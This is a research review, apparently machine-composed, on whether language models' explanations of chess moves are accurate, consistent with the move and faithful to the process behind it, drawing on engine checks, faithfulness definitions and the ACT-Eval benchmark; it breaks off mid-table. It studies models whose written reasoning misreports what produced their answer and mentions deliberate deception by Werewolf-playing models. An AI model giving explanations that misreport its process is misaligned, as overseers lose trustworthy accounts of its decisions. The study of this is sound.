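# Whether language models' explanations are true to the facts of the task: tests with chess, Go and other games

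## Chess positions, engines and the explanations models write

Large language models, which produce text by predicting how it continues, can explain a chess move in the tone of an experienced annotator. Much of the explanation consists of statements about the board, such as which piece attacks which, where the king can go and what happens next. A computer can check many of these statements exactly, so chess and similar board games are convenient for testing whether a model's explanations are true to the facts of its task. In chess, these facts, called the task state, are which piece stands on which square, whose turn it is and which special moves remain available.

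In this example endgame, each side has a king, a rook and three pawns, and it is White's move. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and dots for empty squares.

```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  r . . . . P P P
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White's best move is rook from e1 to e8, which is checkmate. A correct explanation would be that the rook attacks the king along the top row, Black's own pawns occupy f7, g7 and h7, and the rook covers the two remaining squares, f8 and h8. Black cannot capture the rook or block the check.

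A different explanation of the same move could be "Re8 is a powerful fork, hitting the king and the undefended rook on a2 at once, so White wins a rook." (A fork is an attack by one piece on two others.) There is no fork, because a rook moves only along rows and columns, and a2 shares neither with e8. The game also ends before White could capture anything. Still, the explanation reads like ordinary chess writing, and parts of it are true, since the move does attack the king and nothing defends the rook on a2. A grader who looked only at the move would pass both explanations. Sounding convincing, being true, supporting the move and reporting what led the model to it are separate properties of an explanation.

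### Writing down positions and moves

Players name each square by its column, or file (a to h), and its row, or rank (1 to 8). Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) uses this grid to write a whole position as one line of text. The line for the position above is `6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/r4PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 1`. It starts at rank 8 and works down, with digits counting empty squares, so `6k1` means six empty squares, Black's king and one more empty square. The `w` means it is White's turn, which matters here because White can play Re8 checkmate. If it were Black's turn, Black could push the h-pawn one square, and Re8 would then be only a check, because the king could step to h7.

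The two dashes concern castling, a joint move of king and rook, and en passant, a special pawn capture. Under the Laws of Chess of the international chess federation, FIDE (2022), both depend on earlier moves. A king that has moved can never castle, and a player may capture en passant only on the move right after the enemy pawn's two-square advance. A picture of the board therefore does not show the full task state. FEN adds most of the missing information and two move counters, but it does not record earlier positions, which a player needs to claim a draw by repetition.

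FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation* prescribes writing a move as a piece letter and the square of arrival, as in Re8 or Nf3 (N for knight), with no letter for pawns. Optional signs mark a capture (x), a check (+) and checkmate (#). Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN) is the version of this system that computers read. The correct spelling of a move in SAN depends on the other pieces. With knights on g1 and e1, "Nf3" could mean two different moves, so the writer must put Ngf3 or Nef3. The notation of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a protocol for chess software, avoids this problem by giving the squares of departure and arrival, as in e1e8.

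Such choices affect a language model's input because the model reads text in chunks called tokens, which need not match squares or pieces. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found that their model's tokenizer fused strings such as "PPP" in a FEN line, so the model received three pawns on three squares as one token. They tried FEN, FEN with extra spaces, and a text diagram like the one above. The three formats gave similar scores at first, and the researchers chose the diagram after reading the outputs. They also chose UCI over SAN, expecting fewer avoidable errors.

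*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes chess matches in which each model receives the FEN line and all the moves played so far, but no list of legal moves. The model must answer in SAN. After an illegal answer, it is told only that the move was invalid, and it loses the game after a fourth failure in a row.

### What the rules settle and what an engine estimates

A move is legal if it follows the rules for the piece being moved and does not leave or put the player's own king under attack. In the example, White has twenty legal moves: twelve with the rook, two with the king and six with the pawns. A king under attack is in check, and checkmate is a check that no legal move can end.

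A rules library is a program that applies these definitions. The widely used library python-chess lists the legal moves in a position, names the piece on a square, finds every piece that attacks a given square, and detects pins, checks, checkmates and several kinds of draw. It also converts between FEN, SAN and UCI. Given the example position after Re8, it would report checkmate and find no White piece attacking a2. These results would confirm the first explanation and refute the second without any judgment of chess skill.

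Checking an explanation exactly requires choosing one meaning for each term. Under FIDE's definition, a piece attacks a square even if it cannot legally move there because the move would expose its own king. Someone who writes that a pinned bishop "attacks nothing" may mean that it cannot safely move, which can be true, but the statement is usually false under FIDE's definition.

A rules library mostly can't determine whether a move is good, so researchers use an engine, a program that evaluates positions and finds strong moves. An engine explores its own moves, the opponent's replies, and its answers to those, then scores the position at the end of each line. It picks the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best replies. A ply, the unit of search depth, is one move by one player. Finding a forced mate in five moves takes nine plies, five by the winning side and four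 by the opponent.

The principal variation is the sequence of best moves for both sides that the search returns. In the example it is a single ply, Re8#. A sample explanation in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives a longer one, in which Black promotes a pawn to a queen, White's king captures it, and Black's king takes a rook. Prose about a move often retells such a line.

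Engines traditionally state their scores in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. Researchers grade moves by the change in this score,

Δ = V(after) − V(before),

where V is the engine's evaluation from the point of view of the player who moved. A Δ of −21 means that the position became about a fifth of a pawn worse. The unit is somewhat misleading today. According to the documentation of Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, a score of +1.0 now corresponds to a 50% chance of winning, which its developers calibrated on games the engine played against itself. It no longer means that one side has an extra pawn. "White is a pawn up" is a claim about material that anyone can count, while "White is better by one pawn" is an engine's forecast.

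The forecast can also be wrong, because no engine searches every line. Chess has twenty possible first moves and usually more later on, so the number of lines grows rapidly within a few plies. Engines therefore prune, dropping moves that look poor. Stockfish's developers say that at a depth of 50 their program considers about 1.5 moves per ply on average, and so misses some short mates that an exhaustive search would find sooner. Bhaskar and colleagues hold that with enough search, modern engine evaluations and principal variations can serve as an oracle. That seems fair when one move is clearly better than another, but less so when two moves differ by a few centipawns. In one of their tasks, Dionisopoulos and colleagues address this by offering five candidate moves with a set gap in quality between the right answer and the rest. For endgames with few pieces, a more reliable source is the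 tablebase, a precomputed table of results that python-chess can look up.

Elo ratings measure the strength of players rather than the quality of single moves. The system turns a difference in rating into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a point:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available game points, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Ratings measure only the differences between players in the same pool, so each pool needs a fixed reference point, and ratings from separate pools can't be compared. Bhaskar and colleagues rate the general-purpose models GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2071 and 2201, and their own chess-trained model, QUEEN, at 2697. The median grandmaster's rating in fast games on the website Lichess is 2730. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report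 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on a scale that sets their weakest model at zero. Because the two studies use different scales, the gap of almost 900 points between the Gemini ratings doesn't measure improvement between versions.

### How a language model comes to explain a move

A language model writes one token at a time by computing a probability for each possible next token, picking one and adding it to the text. Unlike a chess program, which stores the position and updates it by rule, a language model has to track the pieces using whatever it learned in training. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, stress that experiments have to establish whether it can. A model may write "forks the king and the rook" after "Re8" simply because such words often follow a rook check in chess books. The explanation can come before or after the move. The reasoning trace,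 which a model writes before its final answer, becomes part of the input from which it produces the move, so it may influence the choice, while text written after the move cannot. Some systems only describe a move they are given. Bhaskar and colleagues separate this older work on commentary from newer work in which the model must first find a move and then justify it.

Supervised fine-tuning is one of two kinds of training that shape these texts. Developers show a model example prompts with answers and adjust its parameters (internal weights) to make those answers more probable. Dionisopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters. Some of their examples paired a board with only the best move. Others gave a line of four to six plies and the resulting change in score, and others contained paragraphs of reasoning by a larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. For the task of finding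 a move, they kept a paragraph if the move at the end was good enough. One sample they print ends with the knight move b8c6. Its reasoning places Black's king on e7, mentions a rook on f8 and considers moving a pawn from g7 to g6. The diagram at the top of the sample shows the king on f7, a bishop on f8 and the pawn already on g6. Fine-tuning on this sample makes both the move and the false statements more probable.

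Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. To train a model to find moves, Dionisopoulos and colleagues scored each legal answer by its rank in an engine's ordering of all legal moves, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original model produced a legal move in 8% of test positions, compared with 44% after fine-tuning on single best moves and 93% after reinforcement learning. The average rank of its legal moves rose from 0.56 to 0.64 and then to 0.71. False statements in the reasoning also became rarer, which the researchers describe as a side effect because the reward depended only on the answers.

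### Why board games suit the question, and what they leave out

In chess, the facts needed to check an explanation are fully visible and follow from the moves, whereas in most subjects the checker must first find out what the facts were. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking positions, relies on the fact that a sequence of moves defines one exact board state. A program can list every legal action, and an engine such as Stockfish can score the chosen one without reading the explanation. Much the same is true of Go, where engines such as KataGo can do the scoring.

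Chess also has a long tradition of written explanation. Ciancarini and Pareschi trace it from Wilhelm Steinitz, who in 1889 wanted players to reason from general principles and analogies between positions, to Aron Nimzowitsch, who gave positional play much of its vocabulary (blockade, outpost, prophylaxis). Alexander Kotov later taught players to list candidate moves and work through a tree of variations. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how experts choose a move. A model's explanation therefore belongs to an established genre, and readers can check whether it uses the genre's terms correctly.

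Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026, of which 63 dealt with choosing a move. Only six evaluated whether explanations were correct or useful, and only five evaluated whether the stated reasoning was faithful to the decision.

Even in chess, tools can check only part of an explanation. Sheng (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, counts legality, attacks, material and the state of the board among the things that tools can decide, but holds that computation alone cannot fully settle claims about plans, the coordination of pieces or positional ideas. If a model writes "White should exploit the weak back rank", for example, a program can confirm that Black's king lacks an escape square, but deciding whether White should build a plan on it takes judgment.

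Another difficulty is that a model may repeat an explanation it has seen. Ciancarini and Pareschi raise this concern because public text is full of openings, annotated games and puzzles. Dionisopoulos and colleagues, however, chose chess partly because developers rarely emphasize it in a model's initial training, which makes the effect of new training data easier to isolate than in mathematics or coding. Both points can be true, since a model may have read a great deal of chess and still play it badly. Researchers usually address the risk of repetition by testing models on unfamiliar positions or altered rules, such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces at the start.

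Chess also lacks hidden information, chance and conversation, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues include poker and Werewolf in their platform. In poker, a model that explains a bet by saying its opponent has a weak hand is guessing at cards it cannot see. The organizers reveal both hands after each deal, so a checker could test the guess, but a wrong guess may still have been reasonable given the evidence at the time. In Werewolf, eight players with secret roles talk and then vote on whom to eliminate, and the two werewolves win by deceiving the others. A player's public explanation is part of how it plays, and a werewolf that plays well will often give a false one on purpose.

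## Four properties an explanation can have or lack

A werewolf that votes against a villager can justify the vote by quoting something suspicious the villager said. The quotation may be exact, give a fair reason for the vote, and convince the other players, but it is not why the werewolf voted. An explanation of a chess move can also have some of these properties and lack others, even when no deception is involved.

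### What each property requires

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is true. It depends on the reader as well as the text. A beginner might accept "Re8 is a powerful fork", while a club player would notice that a rook on e8 does not attack a2.

Factual accuracy is the degree to which an explanation's checkable claims are true of the position they describe. An explanation usually covers several positions, and a claim can be true of one but false of another. "The rook attacks the king" is false before Re8 and true after it. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues) therefore defines correctness over the current position and the ones that follow. It treats correctness separately from whether the commentary rightly judges the move as good or bad and whether it covers the ideas an expert would consider most important. For example,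 "The rook moves from e1 to e8" is accurate but covers none of those ideas.

An explanation is consistent with the move if it supports the move the model gave, rather than another move or none. The move need not be the best one. To judge consistency, a reviewer assumes that every statement in the explanation is true, even the false ones, and checks whether they give a reason to prefer this move to the other nineteen legal ones. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) also separates agreement with the model's move from correctness of the solution, and both from plausible language.

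Process faithfulness is whether the explanation reports what actually led the model to its answer. This depends on facts about the model and its input rather than the board, such as whether the model registered the pawns in front of Black's king, whether the prompt mentioned Re8, and whether the model would have played the same move with Black's h-pawn on h6. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness similarly, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They also point out that this definition is incomplete, because researchers have no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them.

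### Why one property does not guarantee another

A reader can tell from the board and the text of an explanation whether it is accurate and whether it supports the move. Judging whether it is process-faithful also requires knowing the history behind it, because different histories can lead to the same text. The table gives four explanations of Re8, each with a history that would make it process-faithful.

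| Explanation of Re8 | Accurate? | Supports Re8 over other moves? | History that would make it process-faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rook attacks the king along the top row, and the king has no escape." | Yes | Yes | The model worked out that the pawns and the rook shut the king in |
| "The rook stands on an open file." | Yes | No | The model picked at random among the rook's moves along a file without pawns |
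| "Re8 captures the knight on e8." | No, e8 is empty | Yes | The model misread the board and registered a knight on e8 |
| "A bishop on b4 attacks the rook, so the rook has to move." | No, Black has no bishop | No | The model registered a bishop that isn't there and moved the rook to a random square |

Now suppose the prompt contained a hint ("a grandmaster suggests Re8") and the model would have played whatever move the hint named. None of the four explanations would then be process-faithful, but their accuracy and their support for the move would not change. The four explanations, each considered under both ways of choosing the move, cover all eight combinations of the three properties, so having two of the properties does not guarantee the third.

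The statement about the open file is true, but it applies equally to all seven rook moves along the e-file, so it could justify six losing moves as well as the best one. One of the seven is checkmate. After any of the other six, Black plays the rook to a1 with check, White can only put the rook back on e1, and Black captures it with checkmate.

The explanation that cites an imaginary knight is the opposite case. A grader who checks claims against the board would mark it wrong. But if the model really did process the position as if a knight were there, this explanation would be the most useful one in the table to a developer trying to repair the model, because it shows what the model misread.

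Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common design that resembles the case of the hint. One component makes a decision, and a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, then justifies it. The training rewards the generator for sounding like a human explainer, and nothing in it ties the text to how the first component decided. A language model that writes its move and then explains it is somewhat better placed, since one network does both and may carry over whatever led to the move. But the model may also just write what people usually write about such moves.

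Usefulness doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text, supposedly to show what its answer depended on. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. In practice, the danger is that readers may mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the attached explanation reflects the program's reasoning.

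### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Researchers who build systems to summarize documents or put tables of data into words use "faithful" in a different sense. They call a text faithful if it sticks to its source. This usage is older than today's chatbots and appears in the title of a 2017 paper on summarization, *Faithful to the Original*.

The best-known study of the problem, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), shows how faithfulness in this sense differs even from truth. Three annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked any text that the article did not support. By this standard, the best of the four systems tested was faithful in 26.9% of cases. The BBC journalists' own summaries did slightly worse, at 23.1%, largely because journalists add background that the article doesn't contain.

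The researchers therefore ran a second check on the systems' unfaithful summaries, in which annotators could consult Wikipedia and a search engine. Another 7.8% of the best system's summaries were unfaithful but true. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues consider such additions acceptable if they make the summary better, but note that the field has no consensus on this.

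In chess the source is the position, and being faithful to it is nearly the same as being true, because the position and the rules determine most of what anyone can check. The exceptions are mainly claims about the past. "Black's rook has just captured a pawn on a2" may be true of the game, but nothing in the FEN line supports it. For board games, then, "factual accuracy" is the plainer name for fidelity to the source, and "process faithfulness" for fidelity to whatever produced the move.

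The researcher Camburu warned against mixing the two, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts Camburu's definition. An objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful, because it can give the correct argument for an answer without describing how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue from the same idea that tests of faithfulness should not ask people how good an explanation is, because people can judge only whether it convinces them. They add that the tests should not use correct answers supplied by people, because a wrong decision needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does.

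In chess, the engine Stockfish supplies the correct answers. Under the second rule, comparing a model's stated line of play with Stockfish's principal variation therefore measures whether the line is good, but not whether the model considered it before moving.

What can a test use instead? Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

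- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Chess provides a counterexample to the assumption that two models with the same outputs reason the same way. A tablebase and a chess engine could pick the same move in every position with few pieces, although the tablebase looks the move up and the engine calculates it. A test built on that assumption would require the same explanation from both.

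Jacovi and Goldberg expect that someone will find a counterexample to any explanation method, because an explanation always simplifies, and they argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, current tests still rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

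### Two tempting inferences

Suppose a model plays Re8 and gives the correct explanation. Many readers would conclude that they now know why it chose the move. Written out, the argument is:

1. Every checkable claim in the explanation is true of the position.
2. The claims support Re8 over the other legal moves.
3. If a true explanation supports the move a model gave, the model gave the move for the reasons in the explanation.
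4. Therefore the model played Re8 because Black's king has no escape.

A rules library can confirm premise 1, and premise 2 also holds because the move is checkmate. Premise 3 is false. The trapped king is a reason why Re8 is good, whoever plays the move and however they found it. In Hebbar and colleagues' benchmark, each model has to explain a move it did not choose in a given position. The stronger models still get most of their checkable statements right. So a model can evidently write a true explanation without having chosen the move for that reason, or at all.

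Premise 3 is easier to defend if it claims only that a true explanation is some evidence about the process that produced the move. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the model would have been to write the same words if the move had come from somewhere else, such as a hint. Almost any annotator would mention the trapped king when explaining a checkmate in one, so mentioning it is weak evidence. An odd mistake can be stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to mention a nonexistent knight on e8 unless something in its processing represented one there. However, the error may have arisen only while the model was writing the explanation.

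The other inference starts from the quality of the move:

1. Re8 is the best move.
2. A model finds the best move only by seeing what makes it best.
3. A model that sees what makes a move best will describe it correctly.
4. Therefore the explanation is right.

Premise 2 is the first to fail here. The model that described a nonexistent knight on e8 found the checkmate by mistake, and a program choosing at random among the twenty legal moves would find it one time in twenty. Strong play doesn't require the reasoning that explanations describe, either. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite work from 2024 in which networks trained on engine-annotated positions reached grandmaster level without explicit search. An explanation that listed calculated variations would misreport how such a network chose its move.

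Premise 3 is doubtful too, since playing and describing are different skills. QUEEN outplays GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro, but its explanations scored lower than theirs when Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade all three for sound use of chess concepts and freedom from invented facts. QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5, GPT-5.6-Sol 3.61 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 3.30. GPT-5.6-Sol may have favored its own texts, but that would not explain Gemini's lead over QUEEN. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), another chess study, scores the chosen move and the quality of the reasoning separately.

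Bhaskar and colleagues also hold that the quality of an explanation depends on the quality of the move. This is partly right, since nobody can correctly argue that a losing move is best. But an explanation for a losing move can still consist entirely of true statements. For example, "Re7 attacks the pawn on f7" is true and supports Re7, but Re7 is one of the six moves that allow Black to force checkmate.

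### Where recent frameworks draw the lines

In their map of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish three questions: whether a system can produce an explanation, whether the explanation is strategically correct and useful, and whether it is faithful. Only nine of their 84 groups of studies dealt with explanation, and the counts for correctness and for faithfulness were even lower. The exact numbers are uncertain because no second coder independently classified the whole collection, but such studies are clearly scarce.

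Their categories are broader than the four properties. "Correct and useful" combines two properties, but a statement such as "the rook moves from e1 to e8" can be correct without being useful. They also use faithfulness in two senses. When reporting results, they ask whether an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the decision, but in the discussion they ask whether it is faithful to "the process or evidence supporting the decision". If a model picks a move, then receives Stockfish's line and retells it, the explanation is faithful only in the second sense, because it matches the evidence for the move but misreports the process.

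In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) require reasoning traces to be both faithful and valid. A trace is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. It is valid if each step is correct under the rules of the domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. A faithful trace can still be wrong, and a trace that looks valid may have played no part in producing the answer.

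The guide turns validity into two numbers. Take N traces, let T_j be the number of steps in trace j, and let v_{j,t} equal 1 if step t passes a check and 0 if it fails. The step validity rate (SVR) and the verified solution rate (VSR) are

SVR = (1/N) Σ_j (1/T_j) Σ_t v_{j,t}

VSR = (1/N) Σ_j Π_t v_{j,t}.

A trace with three true steps and one false step, which places a knight on e8, has a step validity rate of 0.75 and a verified solution rate of 0, because one false step makes the product zero. Both formulas are calculated from the correctness of individual steps. A trace that correctly states "Black's king is on g8" and "the e-file is open" before answering Re8 would score 1 on both, unless the checker also tests whether the steps lead to the move. Trace validity, in the narrow sense that every step is correct, therefore does not include consistency with the move.

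For faithfulness the guide proposes changing a step on which the answer should depend and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. If I_j is the set of changes made to trace j, and f_{j,i} equals 1 when change i has the expected effect, the intervention faithfulness rate (IFR) is

IFR = (1/N) Σ_j (1/|I_j|) Σ_i f_{j,i}.

In the example, a researcher could insert "a black knight on f6 defends e8" into the trace. A model that relies on its trace should then avoid Re8. A model that rechecks the board, finds f6 empty and plays Re8 anyway would lose points for faithfulness, although it has only corrected an error. The measure also captures only whether the text influences the move, which it can do without describing what decided the move. An explanation written after the move would score zero even if it described the process perfectly.

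Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rules out written reasoning as a faithful explanation, arguing that the text is not coupled to the computation. Nwadike and colleagues think researchers should measure and improve imperfect faithfulness, not give up on traces. Their position seems better for reasoning that comes before the answer, since that text may be coupled to the computation and experiments can measure how strongly.

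The vocabulary varies even within chess research. For example, *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes training a model on reasoning built around expert solutions. It contrasts faithfulness to the expert's solution with authentic reasoning, and uses "too faithful" to mean parroting the expert's moves.

| Source | Term | What it refers to | Nearest property |
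|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbar and colleagues | faithful | Commentary that fits the position | Factual accuracy |
| Dionisopoulos and colleagues | faithful | Reasoning that agrees with the chosen move | Consistency with the move |
| *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* | faithful | Reasoning that stays close to a supplied solution | None of the four |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | accurate | A recommended move that is close to the best | None of the four (move quality) |
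| Nwadike and colleagues | valid | Correct steps that agree with the conclusion | Trace validity plus consistency |
| *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* | valid | Tests that alter inputs in ways the model met in training | None of the four (a condition on tests) |

Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that fine-tuning on single best moves led to "unfaithful" reasoning after reinforcement learning. In the table's terms, this is a finding about consistency, but it is also evidence about process faithfulness. If a trace supports one move and the model then plays another, the trace must have left out whatever decided the choice, so the contradiction counts against process faithfulness. Agreement between trace and move is much weaker evidence in its favor, since a model can write a matching argument for a move it has already selected.

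## Accuracy: checking each claim against the board

A program that tests factual accuracy needs the position, the text, and a way to turn sentences into questions that a rules library or an engine can answer. The last of these is the difficult part. The crudest method checks only the pieces and moves a text mentions, while the most thorough is designed to check nearly everything the text says about the board.

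### Looking up named pieces and moves

Dionisopoulos and colleagues collected the reasoning traces that models wrote while looking for the best move in 400 positions. Llama 4 Maverick then drew up two lists from each trace, one of every move it mentioned and one of every piece it placed on a particular square. A chess program tested both lists against the board. If a trace names M moves, of which m are legal, and places P pieces, of which p are where the trace puts them, then

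accuracy = (m + p) / (M + P),

and the hallucination rate is 1 − accuracy.

Only 12% of the moves that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned were legal, compared with 38% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70% for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers' own models, which they trained from Qwen2.5, reached up to 90%.

This lookup doesn't check what the text says about the pieces and moves. In the endgame from the start of the report, the false explanation that Re8 forks the king and the rook on a2 scores 100%, because the lookup checks only that Re8 is legal and that there is a rook on a2, and both are true.

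The lookup can also mark true statements about later positions as false. Suppose a writer correctly rejects Re7 by giving the line in which Black forces checkmate. The table compares the results when a program tests each move of that line on the current board and when it plays the moves in order.

| Move | In UCI | Tested on the current board | Tested after the moves before it |
|---|---|---|---|
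| 1.Re7 | e1e7 | Legal | Legal |
| 1...Ra1+ | a2a1 | Rejected, because it is White's turn | Legal, and check |
| 2.Re1 | e7e1 | Rejected, because e7 is empty | Legal, and White's only move |
| 2...Rxe1# | a1e1 | Rejected, because a1 is empty | Legal, and checkmate |

Three of the four moves fail the first test, although the whole line is correct. If the writer adds that Re8 is therefore better, two of five moves pass, and the lookup would score the argument at 40%, far below the imaginary fork. Black's check could pass by accident if it were written in SAN as "Ra1+", because White's own rook can also go to a1.

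Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that their method may wrongly penalize later moves and the opponent's moves, but they found such cases rare when they reviewed the traces. That is plausible for weak models, which may do little more than list candidate moves for one side. It is less certain for gpt-oss-120b. This model scored 0.96 out of 1 on a separate task of listing a given piece's legal moves, so it is odd that 30% of the moves in its traces were counted as illegal. Some may have been legal in a later position.

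### Playing out the line

A rules library can solve this problem by playing the moves in order and testing each one in the position that the earlier ones produce. It needs input that specifies where a line begins, which moves belong to it and where another line branches off. Prose often leaves the reader to infer these details.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* avoids the difficulty by training models to write to a template. Each example trace covers three candidate moves. For each move, it gives whether the move captures something, gives check or mates, followed by a likely continuation and an estimate of the winning chances. A short program finds each claim by its place in the template, so no language model has to interpret the text. A statement such as "It captures the pawn on f4" is marked right or wrong. An estimated win rate gets full credit if it is close enough to the engine's,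 and less as the gap grows.

However, the program can check only the kinds of claims that the template covers, which do not include forks. The test for continuations is also strict. It counts how many of the model's moves match the engine's principal variation, so a different line of equal strength loses credit.

### Checking ordinary prose claim by claim

In August 2026, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues published ACT-Eval, a method for checking ordinary chess commentary. A language model interprets the text, and chess tools supply the facts. The researchers used GPT-5.4 for the main steps.

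The model first splits the commentary into atomic claims. Each claim must make sense alone, so it must include the moves that lead to the position it describes. In one of the researchers' examples, a commentator writes that White can capture a bishop after Nh5. This makes sense only after the earlier move Nxd7, so the correct version begins "After Nxd7 Nh5". Similarly, the end of the line in the table above would become "After Re7 Ra1+ Re1, Black plays Rxe1 checkmate", which a program can play out and confirm. The model discards remarks about history, the players' intentions and general chess wisdom, along with vague judgments such as "creates pressure".

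It then divides each atomic claim into sub-claims that tools can check. A smaller model labels each sub-claim by type, such as threat, plan or material, and the label determines which further instructions the checking model receives.

In the next stage, GPT-5.4 must call at least one tool before giving its verdicts. It has more than 15 tools, which can identify the piece on a square, list legal moves and attackers, detect pins and open files, play out a line, or get an evaluation from Stockfish. It must also check each claim against the right position, either before or after the move. If one sub-claim is false, the whole atomic claim is marked incorrect. The model also checks any stated connection between sub-claims, such as cause and effect.

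Finally, it compares the commentary with reference claims. The researchers extracted these from experts' annotations, again with GPT-5.4, and human experts reviewed them.

Suppose a commentator writes, "Re8 gives check and attacks the rook on a2. Black's pawns block the king." ACT-Eval might divide it like this:

| Atomic claim | Sub-claim | What the tools return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re8 gives check and attacks the rook on a2 | Re8 gives check | Black's king is in check after the move | True |
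| Re8 gives check and attacks the rook on a2 | Re8 attacks the rook on a2 | The list of squares attacked from e8 does not include a2 | False |
| Black's pawns block the king | Black's pawns block the king | Black pawns stand on f7, g7 and h7 | True |

One of three sub-claims is false, so the sub-claim error rate is 1/3. Factual precision, the share of atomic claims that are correct, is 1/2, because the first sentence is a single atomic claim that counts as incorrect: its statement about the check is true, but its statement about a2 is false. If the model had split that sentence into two atomic claims, precision would have been 2/3 and the error rate would still have been 1/3. Precision therefore depends partly on how finely the model divides the text.

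Atomic recall is the share of the reference claims that the commentary covers. If the expert's two points were that Re8 is checkmate and that the pawns take away the king's escape squares, the example commentary would cover only the second, so its recall would be 1/2.

The third main metric tests whether the commentary recognizes a bad move. It uses a formula from Lichess to convert an engine score of c centipawns into a winning percentage:

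Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1).

A move counts as good if it costs at most 10 percentage points compared with the engine's best move, as an inaccuracy up to 20, as a mistake up to 30, and as a blunder beyond that. The conversion is useful because the same loss in centipawns can matter more in one position than in another. A drop from 0 to −100 costs about 9 points, which still counts as good, while a drop from +1000 to +900 costs only about 1. If a commentary calls F moves bad, B moves really are bad, and T moves are in both groups, then

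F1 = 2T / (F + B).

A commentary that expresses no opinion, like the example, is acceptable for a good move but counts as a miss for a mistake or blunder.

### Claims about positions that have not arisen

Carrying the full sequence of moves solves the problem for complete lines, but commentators often leave out the opponent's moves. A plan such as "White plays Re3 and then Rg3" skips Black's reply. ACT-Eval's tool fills such gaps with random legal moves and returns up to three branches. A statement that something can happen passes if at least one branch allows it, while a statement that something must happen, or that the opponent cannot stop it, passes only if it holds in every sampled branch.

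Plans pass easily under these rules. After Re3, Black can give check on a1 and then checkmate, just as after Re7. But most of Black's replies allow Rg3, so the statement that White can continue with Rg3 would probably pass. Threats also pass easily, because they count as true if the threatened move is legal, even if it is poor. "Re7 threatens Rxf7" would pass, although Black's king could capture the rook. Only a claim about the outcome, such as "Re7 wins a pawn", requires an engine evaluation.

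Some words have to be read the way chess players use them. In one of the benchmark's reference claims, a queen check on h4 forces White's king to g1. White could legally block the check with a bishop, but Black would capture the bishop with checkmate. The claim is still true, because ACT-Eval's instructions define a reply as forced if every alternative is at least as bad. But a wrong square, piece or color makes a claim false, however natural the claim sounds.

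These conventions are reasonable for writing aimed at people, but they affect the scores. A stricter checker would count some empty threats and losing plans as errors.

### How often models got the facts wrong

The benchmark contains 325 pairs of a position and a move. Of these, 75 come from Irving Chernev's textbook *Logical Chess: Move by Move* and 50 from annotated games in the 2026 Candidates tournaments, which select challengers for the world championships. These 125 have expert reference claims. The other 200 pairs come from 100 positions in which a model of human play predicts that people are likely to make a mistake. Each position appears once with the engine's best move and once with the predicted mistake.

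Hebbar and colleagues gave six models the position in FEN notation and the move, and asked for an explanation suitable for a club player. Four of the models also wrote explanations with access to the chess tools. The table gives the results in percent, first without tools and then with them.

| Model | False sub-claims | Fully correct atomic claims | Expert claims covered | F1 for bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
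| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 → 6.7 | 74.2 → 52.0 | 58.2 → 48.2 | 25.4 → 64.7 |
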